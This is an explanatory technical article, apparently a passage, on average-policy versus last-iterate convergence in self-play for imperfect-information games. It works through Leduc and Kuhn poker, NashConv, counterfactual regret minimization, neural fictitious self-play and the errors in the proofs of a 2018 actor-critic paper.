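# Average-policy and last-iterate convergence in self-play learning for imperfect-information games

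## What are the average policy and the current policy, and how are they judged in Leduc poker?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having copies of one learning algorithm play each other repeatedly, each adjusting its behaviour to the results. It works well in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, and a good player has to act partly at random, because someone who raises only on strong cards soon reveals them. For two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, several self-play algorithms come with a proof that the average of all the policies from a run approaches an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. The proof often does not cover the current policy, the one the algorithm holds at a given moment, which may circle the equilibrium or drift away from it.

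This matters in practice because a trained neural network is a current policy. Computing the average policy from a long series of networks requires extra steps, which introduce errors.

### Games with hidden information

*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a software library of games and learning algorithms, gives the standard definitions. A history is the full sequence of actions since the start of the game, including chance moves such as the deal. An information state groups the histories that the player about to act cannot tell apart. In poker, those histories differ only in the opponent's private cards. Rock-paper-scissors also fits these definitions if the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the second player chooses. The second player then has a single information state containing three histories.

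A policy assigns a probability to each legal action in each information state. Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done. All histories in an information state then contain the same sequence of past decisions by the player who acts there, and the averaging formula below depends on this.

A best response is a policy that achieves the highest possible return against a fixed opponent. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the best worst-case return. Heinrich and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that rational learners in self-play can settle only on an equilibrium. Some poker research instead aims to win as much as possible from weak opponents, which equilibrium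 play does not do.

### Leduc poker and Kuhn poker

Leduc poker came out of research on beating weak opponents. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) considered equilibrium play too pessimistic and wanted programs that model an opponent's weaknesses. They built Leduc hold'em as a small stand-in for Texas hold'em that keeps some of its strategy.

Leduc poker uses six cards, a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Both players put one chip in the pot and receive one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card and a second round follows. A player can fold, call (match what the opponent has put in, which may require adding nothing) or raise. A raise adds 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, and each round allows at most two raises. If nobody folds, a player whose private card matches the rank of the public card wins. Otherwise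 the higher private card wins (*Pipeline PSRO*, 2020), and equal ranks split the pot. The most a player can lose is 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 13 chips. The second player has a slight advantage. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, solved the game exactly by linear programming and found that the first player loses about 0.0856 chips a hand when both play an equilibrium.

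*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of the game as 936 information states, which matches a count from the rules. A betting round has six decision points: at the opening, after a check, after a raise, after a check and a raise, after two raises, and after a check and two raises. With six possible private cards, the first round has 6 × 6 = 36 information states. Five betting sequences lead to the second round, which also has six decision points. There are 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of private and public cards, so the second round adds 5 × 6 × 30 = 900 information states. This count treats two cards of the same rank as different, although suits never affect who wins. Merging them would leave 288 information states.

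In Kuhn poker, each of two players starts with two chips, puts one in the pot and receives one card from a deck of three. The only possible bet is the remaining chip. The game has four decision points and three possible cards at each, which makes 12 information states. Leduc poker has 78 times as many. *α-Rank* (2019) gives the ratio as about 50, which is a slip.

Games this small serve as tests because researchers can measure exactly how far a policy is from equilibrium. The measurement needs a best response, and finding one means covering the whole game tree. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, only one player has decisions left to make, so the best response can be calculated backwards from the end of the game. At each information state, the calculation weights the possible histories by how likely chance and the opponent are to produce them, picks the action with the highest expected value,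 and passes that value up the tree. This takes little time in Leduc, but limit Texas hold'em has on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> states, and Southey and colleagues remark that even a best response is hard to compute there. Researchers who work on large games often measure exploitability in only part of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), for instance, reports it for a cut-down no-limit hold'em with one size of chip stack and one set of four public cards. Kuhn and Leduc poker have therefore stayed in use, most recently in *AlphaExploitem* (2026). However, a plain table can hold an entire Leduc policy, so success in Leduc is weak evidence that a method scales.

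Papers that report results "in Leduc" do not always use the same game. In their 2017 experiments, Lanctot and colleagues offered the learner all three actions at every decision, legal or not, so it had to learn the rules along with the strategy. If it picked an illegal action, it received a reward of −14, one chip worse than the largest possible loss, and the environment made a random legal move instead. Because the other player received no matching gain, this variant was not zero-sum, and theorems about zero-sum games do not strictly apply to it. To score each learned policy, the team removed the illegal actions, rescaled the remaining probabilities and computed exploitability in the original game. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) trained on the same variant in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*.

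### NashConv and exploitability

Write $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when both players follow the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The most that player $i$ could gain by switching to a best response, while the opponent carries on as before, is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent's policy. NashConv is the sum of these gains, $\delta_1(\pi) + \delta_2(\pi)$. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players of rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, for example, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, and NashConv is 2. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, so NashConv also equals the total that two best responders would win, one in each seat.

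Exploitability is usually NashConv divided by the number of players, so in two-player Leduc poker it is half of NashConv. It is the average amount a perfect adversary would win per hand if it played each seat half the time.

Exploitability and NashConv differ by a factor of two, which matters when comparing the best-known Leduc figure with other results. Heinrich and Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each player trains one network to respond to the opponent's past behaviour and a second to imitate the average of its own past responses. They reported an exploitability of 0.06, defined as the average payoff of the best responders. Perolat and colleagues converted this to a NashConv of 0.12 before comparing it with their own best result of 0.10. Without the conversion, their result would have looked worse than NFSP's. The conversion follows Heinrich and Silver's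 definition, but they also state that an exploitability of 2δ yields at least a δ-equilibrium, which fits a sum better than an average, so the converted figure is slightly uncertain.

Other sources also use these terms inconsistently. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues defined the sum and noted that it is called exploitability in two-player games. The *OpenSpiel* guide defines exploitability as the average, and a caption on its Leduc results says the lowest exploitability in any single run was around 0.2. Perolat and colleagues cite 0.2 as the best NashConv that the library's algorithms achieve. If both figures come from the same runs, one of the labels is off by a factor of two. For comparison, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method that stores its policy in a table, reached a NashConv of 0.0636 after 500 passes through the two-player game.

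### Current, average and best iterate

A self-play run produces a sequence of joint policies $\pi^1, \pi^2, \dots, \pi^T$. The current policy, or last iterate, is $\pi^T$. The average policy combines all $T$ policies. The best iterate is the policy in the sequence with the lowest NashConv. A theorem that the best iterate converges guarantees that good policies appear during the run but does not specify when, so a researcher must evaluate the candidates to find one, which is easy in Leduc but often impossible in a large game.

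Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. The current policy has a NashConv of 2 at every step, so neither it nor the best iterate ever improves. But after each full cycle, each player's average policy is one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors, which is the equilibrium and has a NashConv of zero.

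In a two-player zero-sum game, if the current policy converges to equilibrium, the average policy does too. The NashConv of the average is never higher than the mean NashConv of the policies being averaged, because an adversary must choose a single response to the average but can tailor a response to each policy when facing them one at a time. A convergence guarantee for the current policy is therefore stronger than one for the average.

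Published plots can show different kinds of policy on the same axis. In the Leduc experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, the NFSP line shows the NashConv of its average policy, while the lines for their own actor-critic learners show the NashConv of the current policy. Actor-critic learners train a policy together with an estimate of how much each action is worth.

### How to average policies in a sequential game

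In rock-paper-scissors, averaging means adding up the probabilities and dividing by the number of policies. In a game with several moves that recipe gives the wrong answer, because different policies reach a given decision with different frequency. Let $\rho_i^t(s)$ be the probability that player $i$'s own choices under policy $\pi_i^t$ lead to information state $s$: the product of the probabilities of the actions that the player has to take on the way there. Perfect recall makes this a single number for the whole information state. The average policy is then

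$$\bar\pi_i^T(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_i^t(s)\, \pi_i^t(a \mid s)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_i^t(s)}.$$

Take a player with two past policies. The first reaches some state with probability 0.9 and always plays action A there. The second reaches it with probability 0.1 and always plays B. The average policy plays A with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.9.$$

The correct average at that state is 90% A, whereas the plain mean of the two policies would be 50% A. Suppose a player tosses a coin before each game to decide which policy to use, and chance and the opponent never prevent the player from reaching the state. Over 1,000 games, the player uses each policy about 500 times. The first policy reaches the state about 450 times and plays A each time, while the second reaches it only about 50 times and plays B. The player therefore chooses A in about 450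 of 500 visits, or 90%. The weighted formula reproduces this player's behavior exactly, and the convergence proofs apply to that behavior, not to the plain mean.

The formula omits the opponent's probabilities because they would cancel in the division, as Lanctot and colleagues noted in 2017 when they used the same conversion to score mixtures of neural networks.

### What averaging costs

A tabular algorithm needs a second table to compute the average policy. On each iteration, CFR adds $\rho_i^t(s)\,\pi_i^t(a \mid s)$ to a running total for every information state and action. At the end, it divides each total by the sum of the totals for that state. The extra memory is negligible in Leduc.

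Neural networks have no such table, and averaging their weights does not average their policies. This is true even for a policy with one weight $\theta$ that plays action A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it plays A half the time, and at $\theta = 4$ it plays A 98.2% of the time. The mean of those two policies plays A 74.1% of the time if both reach the state equally often, but the policy with the mean weight, $\theta = 2$, plays it 88.1% of the time. Hidden layers make the problem worse because two networks can compute the same policy with quite different weights.

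Another way to get the average policy is to keep every old network and draw one at random before each game. This gives the correct average, but the number of stored networks grows throughout training.

NFSP trains its second network on a buffer of past behaviour. In the Leduc experiments, the buffer held 2 million entries, more than 2,000 for each information state in the game. Heinrich and Silver filled it by reservoir sampling, which gives every past action an equal chance of still being in the buffer. When they kept only a sliding window of recent play instead, learning diverged. In a separate test with exact tables instead of networks, they replaced the true average with one that gave the newest policy a fixed weight, and progress appeared to level off.

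Averaging does not bring every learner close to equilibrium. In another experiment, Heinrich and Silver trained a separate network to average the behaviour of a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm for single-player problems, without letting the average influence play. The Q-network's own policy was highly exploitable, as one would expect of a policy that never randomizes, and its average behaviour did not approach equilibrium either. The guarantees for averages depend on how the underlying learner updates. They usually require it to have low regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have done much better in hindsight.

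These difficulties are a large part of why researchers study the current policy. Srinivasan and colleagues say that computing an average policy is complex and may be worse with neural networks because of the large buffers. Perolat and colleagues say such networks are inherently difficult to average over time.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Many of the methods that try to make the current policy converge add a term that keeps it random or keeps it close to some other policy. Two quantities measure this. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ over actions is

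$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a policy that plays two actions half the time each has an entropy of 0.693, and one that plays them 90% and 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325. An entropy bonus of weight $\eta$ adds $\eta H(p)$ to what the learner maximizes, so the learner gives up a little payoff in exchange for randomness. The sign convention varies between papers. Perolat and colleagues define entropy as $\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$, without the minus sign, and their learner subtracts it, which is equivalent.

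The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ lies from a second distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 = 0.368$. This equals the gap between the two entropies, 0.693 − 0.325, because when $q$ is uniform, a penalty on KL divergence from $q$ and a reward for entropy differ only by a constant. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, and swapping $p$ and $q$ in the example gives 0.511. It becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an action that $p$ sometimes plays, so the reference policy $q$ normally has to give every action a positive probability.

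## Why does counterfactual regret minimization guarantee only the average policy?

CFR's guarantee comes from a theorem showing that when regret is low, the average policy is close to equilibrium. The proof does not bound how far the current policy is from equilibrium.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players have played $T$ rounds with joint policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$. Player $i$'s average external regret is

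$$R_i^T = \frac{1}{T} \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^t) - u_i(\pi^t) \right].$$

External regret, $R_i^T$, is how much more the player would have earned per round by using the best single policy throughout, against the same sequence of opponent policies. It is less strict than measures such as internal regret, which also considers replacing one particular action with another wherever the player used it. A regret minimizer is an algorithm that, whatever the opponent does, drives $R_i^T$ to zero or below.

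The theorem says that if both players of a two-player zero-sum game have average regret at most $\varepsilon$, the NashConv of their average policies is at most $2\varepsilon$. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, a set of lecture notes, proves it by adding the two regrets:

$$R_1^T + R_2^T = \max_{\pi_1'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2^t) + \max_{\pi_2'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} u_2(\pi_1^t, \pi_2') - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left[ u_1(\pi^t) + u_2(\pi^t) \right].$$

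The last sum is zero because the game is zero-sum. The next step uses linearity. A fixed policy earns the same against the opponent's average policy as it earns, on average, against the $T$ separate policies:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2^t) = u_1(\pi_1', \bar\pi_2^T).$$

The same holds for player 2, so

$$R_1^T + R_2^T = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \bar\pi_2^T) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\bar\pi_1^T, \pi_2') = \mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\pi^T).$$

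The NashConv of the average policy therefore equals the sum of the two regrets, which is at most $2\varepsilon$.

In a sequential game, the linearity step works only with the reach-weighted average. A player's expected payoff is linear in the probability $\rho_i(z)$ that the player's own choices lead to each ending $z$, but $\rho_i(z)$ is a product of action probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Weighting by reach solves this problem because the numerator of the averaging formula at one information state, $\sum_t \rho_i^t(s)\,\pi_i^t(a \mid s)$, is the denominator at the player's next one. These terms cancel when the averaged action probabilities are multiplied along a path, so the average policy's $\rho_i(z)$ is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \rho_i^t(z)$, as linearity requires.

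Each round's payoffs, $u_1(\pi^t)$ and $u_2(\pi^t)$, cancel in the second line of the proof, and the remaining terms depend only on the average policy. Reordering the rounds would change neither the regrets nor the average policy, but it could make any of the $T$ policies the last one. The players who cycle together through rock, paper and scissors tie every round, and any fixed choice would also have broken even over a full cycle. They therefore have zero regret after each full cycle, yet none of their policies is near equilibrium.

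The payoffs cancel only when both players' payoffs come from the same pair of policies. Many implementations update one player at a time, which gives far better results in practice according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018). The second player's regret is then computed against the first player's new policy, so the payoffs no longer cancel. In *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) reproduce a two-action game in which both players have zero regret by this measure, but the NashConv of their average policies stays at 0.5. They recover the guarantee for CFR by proving that its update never leaves a player worse off against the opponent policy that player has just faced.

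### How CFR keeps regret low

One could apply a regret minimizer to a sequential game by treating every deterministic policy as a single action in a matrix game. In Leduc poker, each player has 468 information states, each with at least two legal actions, so the matrix would have more than 10<sup>140</sup> rows. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) avoided building this matrix by running a small regret minimizer at each information state.

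On each iteration, CFR computes a counterfactual value for every action $a$ at every information state $s$:

$$v_i^t(s, a) = \sum_{h \in s} \rho_{-i}^t(h)\, u_i(\pi^t \mid h, a).$$

Here $\rho_{-i}^t(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent play towards history $h$, and $u_i(\pi^t \mid h, a)$ is the expected payoff if the player takes $a$ at $h$ and both players follow $\pi^t$ afterwards. The value is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $s$, as if the player had tried to go there, so information states that the current policy avoids still receive updates.

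A player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. The opponent holds the jack or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. Suppose the opponent currently always bets with the king and bets with the jack half the time. Multiplying each deal's probability by the probability of a bet gives weights of 1/6 for the king and 1/12 for the jack. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6. Folding loses 1 chip either way, so its value is −1/4. If the player currently calls half the time, the value of the current policy at this state is −5/24.

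The regret for an action in one iteration is its value minus the value of the current policy:

$$r^t(s, a) = v_i^t(s, a) - \sum_b \pi_i^t(b \mid s)\, v_i^t(s, b).$$

In the example it is +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for folding. CFR adds these numbers to a running total $C^t(s, a)$ for each action. Regret matching then sets the next policy in proportion to the positive totals:

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max(C^t(s, a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(C^t(s, b), 0)}.$$

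If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random. If the Kuhn example were the first iteration, the player would call every time in the second.

Regret matching drives average regret toward zero because its policy is proportional to the positive regret totals. Multiplying each action's new regret by its positive total gives products that sum to zero, so the sum of the squared positive totals grows by at most $\Delta^2 |A|$ in a round, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ is the number of actions. After $T$ rounds no total exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, so the average regret at the state is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$.

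Low regret at each information state has to add up to low regret in the whole game. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{s} \max\!\left(0,\ \max_a \frac{C^T(s, a)}{T}\right),$$

where the sum runs over player $i$'s information states. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. What a player could have gained from some state onwards is at most the gain from changing the action there plus the gains available at the player's next states. With perfect recall, different actions lead to different next states, so the sum counts none of them twice.

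Together the two bounds give

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{S}_i| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information states. By the regret theorem, the NashConv of the average policy also shrinks at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still gives CFR's guarantee in this form, and *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) relies on the same theorem about averages.

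The bound is very loose. In Leduc, payoffs range from −13 to 13 and no state has more than three actions, so the formula gives a NashConv of at most about 42,000/√T. Tabular CFR reached a NashConv of 0.0636 after 500 iterations, but the bound guarantees that value only after about 440 billion. Zinkevich and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for poker, where all betting is public. It replaces the number of information states (468 in Leduc) with the number of betting sequences at which the player acts (18). Even this bound guarantees 0.0636 only after about 650 million iterations.

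Their experiments used simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em that group similar hands together. The largest had 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> game states. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average policy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game. The number of iterations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of information states, whereas in the general bound it grows with the square of that number.

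### A worked example

In a matrix game each player makes one decision, and CFR reduces to plain regret matching. Consider the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the entries are payments from the column player to the row player. In equilibrium each player chooses the first action with probability 11/13, or about 0.846, and the row player wins 9/13 on average.

Both players start by mixing their two actions 50–50. In round 1, the row player's first action is worth 0 and the second is worth 4.5, while the current policy earns 2.25. The regrets are therefore −2.25 and +2.25, so the row player switches entirely to the second action. The column player's regrets are +2.25 and −2.25, so the column player switches entirely to the first action.

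In each of rounds 2 and 3, the row player loses 1 and would have won 1 with the first action. This adds 2 per round to the first action's total, raising it from −2.25 to 1.75. The second action's total is still 2.25, so in round 4 the row player chooses the first action with probability 1.75/(1.75 + 2.25) = 0.4375. The table continues the calculation, giving each player's probability of choosing the first action.

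| Round | Current policy (row, column) | NashConv of current | Average policy (row, column) | NashConv of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 4.50 | 0.500, 0.500 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0.250, 0.750 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0.167, 0.833 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.438, 1 | 1.13 | 0.234, 0.875 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.676, 1 | 0.65 | 0.323, 0.900 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.994, 1 | 1.93 | 0.435, 0.917 | 0.96 |
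| 21 | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 0.838, 0.976 | 0.28 |
| 26 | 1, 0 | 11.00 | 0.870, 0.855 | 0.27 |

After five rounds the current policy has a NashConv of 0.65, against 1.15 for the average, but this advantage is temporary. From round 7 to round 21 both players choose their first action every time. The column player could gain 2 per round by switching, but its cumulative regret for the second action is about −30 after the early rounds, when that action would have done very badly, and takes fifteen rounds to rise above zero.

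Throughout those fifteen rounds, the players' largest regret totals stay at 3.53 and 2.25. The NashConv of the average policy is their sum divided by the number of rounds, 5.78/$T$, so it keeps falling while the current policy does not change. The column player then switches to the second action before the row player reacts. In rounds 25 and 26, the current policy has a NashConv of 11, the highest possible in this game, while the average policy is close to equilibrium.

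### How neural systems keep the average

Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, notes that CFR's current policy typically does not converge, although the current policy of CFR+, a faster variant, often does in practice. Systems that replace CFR's tables with neural networks have therefore needed some way to represent the average policy.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) builds on fictitious play, an older method in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average behaviour. The convergence theorem for fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games also concerns the average. Heinrich and Silver train NFSP's averaging network on a buffer of information states and the actions the player chose there. NFSP adds to this buffer only while the player is following its best-response network, which in the Leduc experiments was a tenth of the time. The rest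 of the time, the player follows the average policy, so that the opponent learns to respond to something close to the average. Because the buffer is filled through actual play, states appear in it as often as the player's past policies reached them, so the data needs no separate reach weighting.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep CFR, which trains a value network for each player to predict the regrets that tabular CFR would have accumulated. Regret matching on the network's outputs gives the current policy. A separate memory stores information states with the current policy's full action probabilities and the iteration number. After the last iteration, Deep CFR trains one more network on this memory to represent the average policy, giving later iterations more weight. The paper proves that regret falls to a level that depends on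 the value network's error, so regret is no longer guaranteed to reach zero. Fitting the final network adds further error. In a two-round version of Texas hold'em with more than 10<sup>12</sup> histories, Deep CFR reached a NashConv of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, against 47 for NFSP.

Single Deep CFR omits the final network. It keeps the value network from every iteration and draws one for each game, favoring later ones. If the value networks were perfect, this would reproduce the weighted average exactly. Deep CFR's average could still differ from it, because its memory holds only a sample of past play. Steinberger found that Single Deep CFR had lower exploitability in Leduc when both methods used the same value networks. In a larger poker game, the two versions of the average differed little at a player's first decision and much more after several actions.

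The past value networks took little storage. In that larger game they used 120 megabytes of disk space, while each of Deep CFR's policy memories needed about 25 gigabytes. Steinberger estimates that even 25,000 such networks would fit in 10 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues suggest that a subset of the old networks may be enough for strong play, but in Steinberger's Leduc test, keeping a random sample of up to 1,000 networks made exploitability level off and oscillate.

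## What did the 2018 actor-critic paper prove about convergence?

CFR sweeps through the whole game on every iteration, which requires a complete model of the rules and access to both players' policies. An actor-critic, like most reinforcement learners, works with less. It plays the game and adjusts its policy at the states it visits, based on what it wins or loses. Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether an actor-critic also keeps regret low, which would give it CFR's guarantee for the average policy. They found an exact relation between the quantities the two methods use and derived two regret bounds from it, but both proofs contain an error, which they describe in an appendix added later. With the correction, neither bound guarantees that even the average policy approaches equilibrium, and the paper has no theorem about the current policy.

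### The actor, the critic and three update rules

The actor is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic estimates $q(s,a)$, the average payoff the player goes on to receive after taking action $a$ at information state $s$. Averaging these estimates over the policy's own action probabilities gives the value of the state, $\bar q(s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, q(s,b)$. The advantage of an action is the difference

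$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - \bar q(s).$$

An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's current mixture. The three update rules in the paper use the advantages of all actions at once. Writing $x^+$ for $\max(x, 0)$, they are

$$\text{QPG:}\quad \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

$$\text{RPG:}\quad -\sum_a \nabla_\theta \left(A(s,a)\right)^+$$

$$\text{RMPG:}\quad \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s) \left(A(s,a)\right)^+$$

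Q-based policy gradient (QPG) raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Regret policy gradient (RPG) adjusts the policy to reduce the sum of the positive advantages, holding the critic's estimates fixed. Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) resembles QPG but counts negative advantages as zero, as regret matching does.

Neural networks usually produce probabilities through a softmax, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{y(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{y(s,b)}$, where the scores $y(s,a)$ are called logits. The table shows how much each rule changes the logits, before scaling by the step size, for a player choosing among three actions.

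| Action | Probability | Estimated value | Advantage | QPG | RPG | RMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.216 |
| Call | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.140 |
| Fold | 0.2 | −1 | −1.9 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.076 |

RPG's changes equal QPG's multiplied by the number of actions with positive advantages, which is two here. When only two actions are available, at most one can have a positive advantage, so the rules are identical. With three, as in Leduc, RPG's step is at most double. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the two behaved so similarly in their experiments. RMPG lowers the logit for calling even though calling has a positive advantage. It does not account for how bad folding is, so most of the reduction that offsets the increase for raising falls on calling.

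### Advantages are rescaled regrets

The critic's value $q(s,a)$ is an average over the histories in $s$, weighted by how likely each one is once play has reached $s$. By Bayes' rule, the weight of history $h$ is

$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{\rho_i(s)\,\rho_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s} \rho_i(s)\,\rho_{-i}(h')} = \frac{\rho_{-i}(h)}{B_{-i}(s)}, \qquad B_{-i}(s) = \sum_{h' \in s} \rho_{-i}(h').$$

Under perfect recall, the player's own probability $\rho_i(s)$ cancels. $B_{-i}(s)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent play towards $s$. CFR's counterfactual value uses the same weights $\rho_{-i}(h)$ without dividing by their sum, so $q(s,a)$ is the counterfactual value divided by $B_{-i}(s)$. Subtracting the value of the state from both sides gives

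$$A(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{B_{-i}(s)},$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the regret that CFR would add to its running total on that iteration.

In the earlier Kuhn poker example, where a player with the queen faces a bet, the weights were 1/6 for the king and 1/12 for the jack, so $B_{-i}(s) = 1/4$. The opponent therefore holds the king two thirds of the time, which makes calling worth −2/3 chips and folding worth −1. If the player calls half the time, the advantages are +1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding. CFR's regrets for the same decision were +1/24 and −1/24, which are these advantages multiplied by $B_{-i}(s)$.

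If the opponent instead bets only 1% of the time with the king and 0.5% with the jack, the odds on the king are the same, so the advantages stay at ±1/6. But CFR's regrets fall to 1/2400, because the situation rarely arises. Advantages and regrets are equal only when chance and the opponent are certain to play towards the state, as in a deterministic game with one player. The difference matters because CFR's guarantee for the whole game depends on "appropriately weighting feedback" from each state (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025).

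### The two theorems

Both theorems concern a tabular policy whose parameters are the action probabilities, with no softmax. On each iteration, the learner takes a gradient step at every information state. The resulting numbers may be negative or not add up to 1, so the learner replaces them with the nearest valid set of probabilities, an operation called projection onto the simplex. For example, if probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 change by +0.5 and −0.1, the result is 1.2 and 0.2, and the nearest valid pair is 1 and 0. Adding the same number to every entry does not change the projection. Because the values $q(s,a)$ and the advantages differ by the same number for every action in a state, the learner can step along either and get the same policy.

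The method comes from Zinkevich's *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (2003), which showed that if a player uses it in a repeated game, their average regret approaches zero whatever the opponent does. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, total regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Srinivasan and colleagues put one copy of this method at each information state, where CFR uses regret matching.

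Theorem 1 covers ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts the policy to increase the expected payoff of the whole game. Changing the policy at $s$ affects that payoff only in games that reach $s$, so the update at $s$ has to include the player's own probability of reaching it. The theorem uses a step size of $\rho_i^t(s)\,B_{-i}^t(s)/\sqrt{t}$ along the advantages. By the identity above, the actual step is $\rho_i^t(s)\,r^t(s,a)/\sqrt{t}$. A learner that plays a batch of sampled games and updates the states it visits doesn't need to calculate the two reach probabilities, because it visits $s$ with probability $\rho_i^t(s)\,B_{-i}^t(s)$ and its expected step already includes them.

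As first published, the bound on player $i$'s total regret was

$$T\,R_i^T \le \frac{|\mathcal{S}_i|}{\rho_i^{\min}} \left( \sqrt{T} + \left(\sqrt{T} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) |A|\, \Delta^2 \right),$$

where $\rho_i^{\min}$ is the lowest probability with which the player's own choices led to any state during the run. If some policy went towards a state only once in a thousand games, the bound was a thousand times looser. The theorem also assumes that every action always keeps a positive probability, although projection can set a probability to exactly zero, as in the example above.

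Theorem 2 removes the division by $\rho_i^{\min}$ by changing what the learner maximizes. At each state, the learner now improves its expected payoff from that state onwards, however rarely it goes there. The step is $A(s,a)/\sqrt{t}$, which equals $r^t(s,a)/(B_{-i}^t(s)\sqrt{t})$. In the Kuhn example, the first update raises the probability of calling from 0.5 to 0.667, compared with 0.521 under Theorem 1 if the player checks with the queen half the time. However, *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) points out that a regret bound of this kind is undefined when the opponent stops playing towards a state, because it divides by $B_{-i}(s)$, which is then zero.

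If the published bounds had been correct, average regret would have shrunk in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the average policy would have converged as it does in CFR.

### The error in the proofs

Under Theorem 1, projected gradient ascent bounds the weighted total regret at each state, $\sum_t \rho_i^t(s)\,r^t(s,a)$. CFR's theorem, which *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (2019) restates, requires a bound on the plain total $\sum_t r^t(s,a)$, in which every iteration counts equally. The original proof derived the second bound from the first by dividing by the smallest weight. That step would be valid if every regret were positive. When some are negative, the weights may fall mostly on those, so the weighted total can be low even when the plain total is high.

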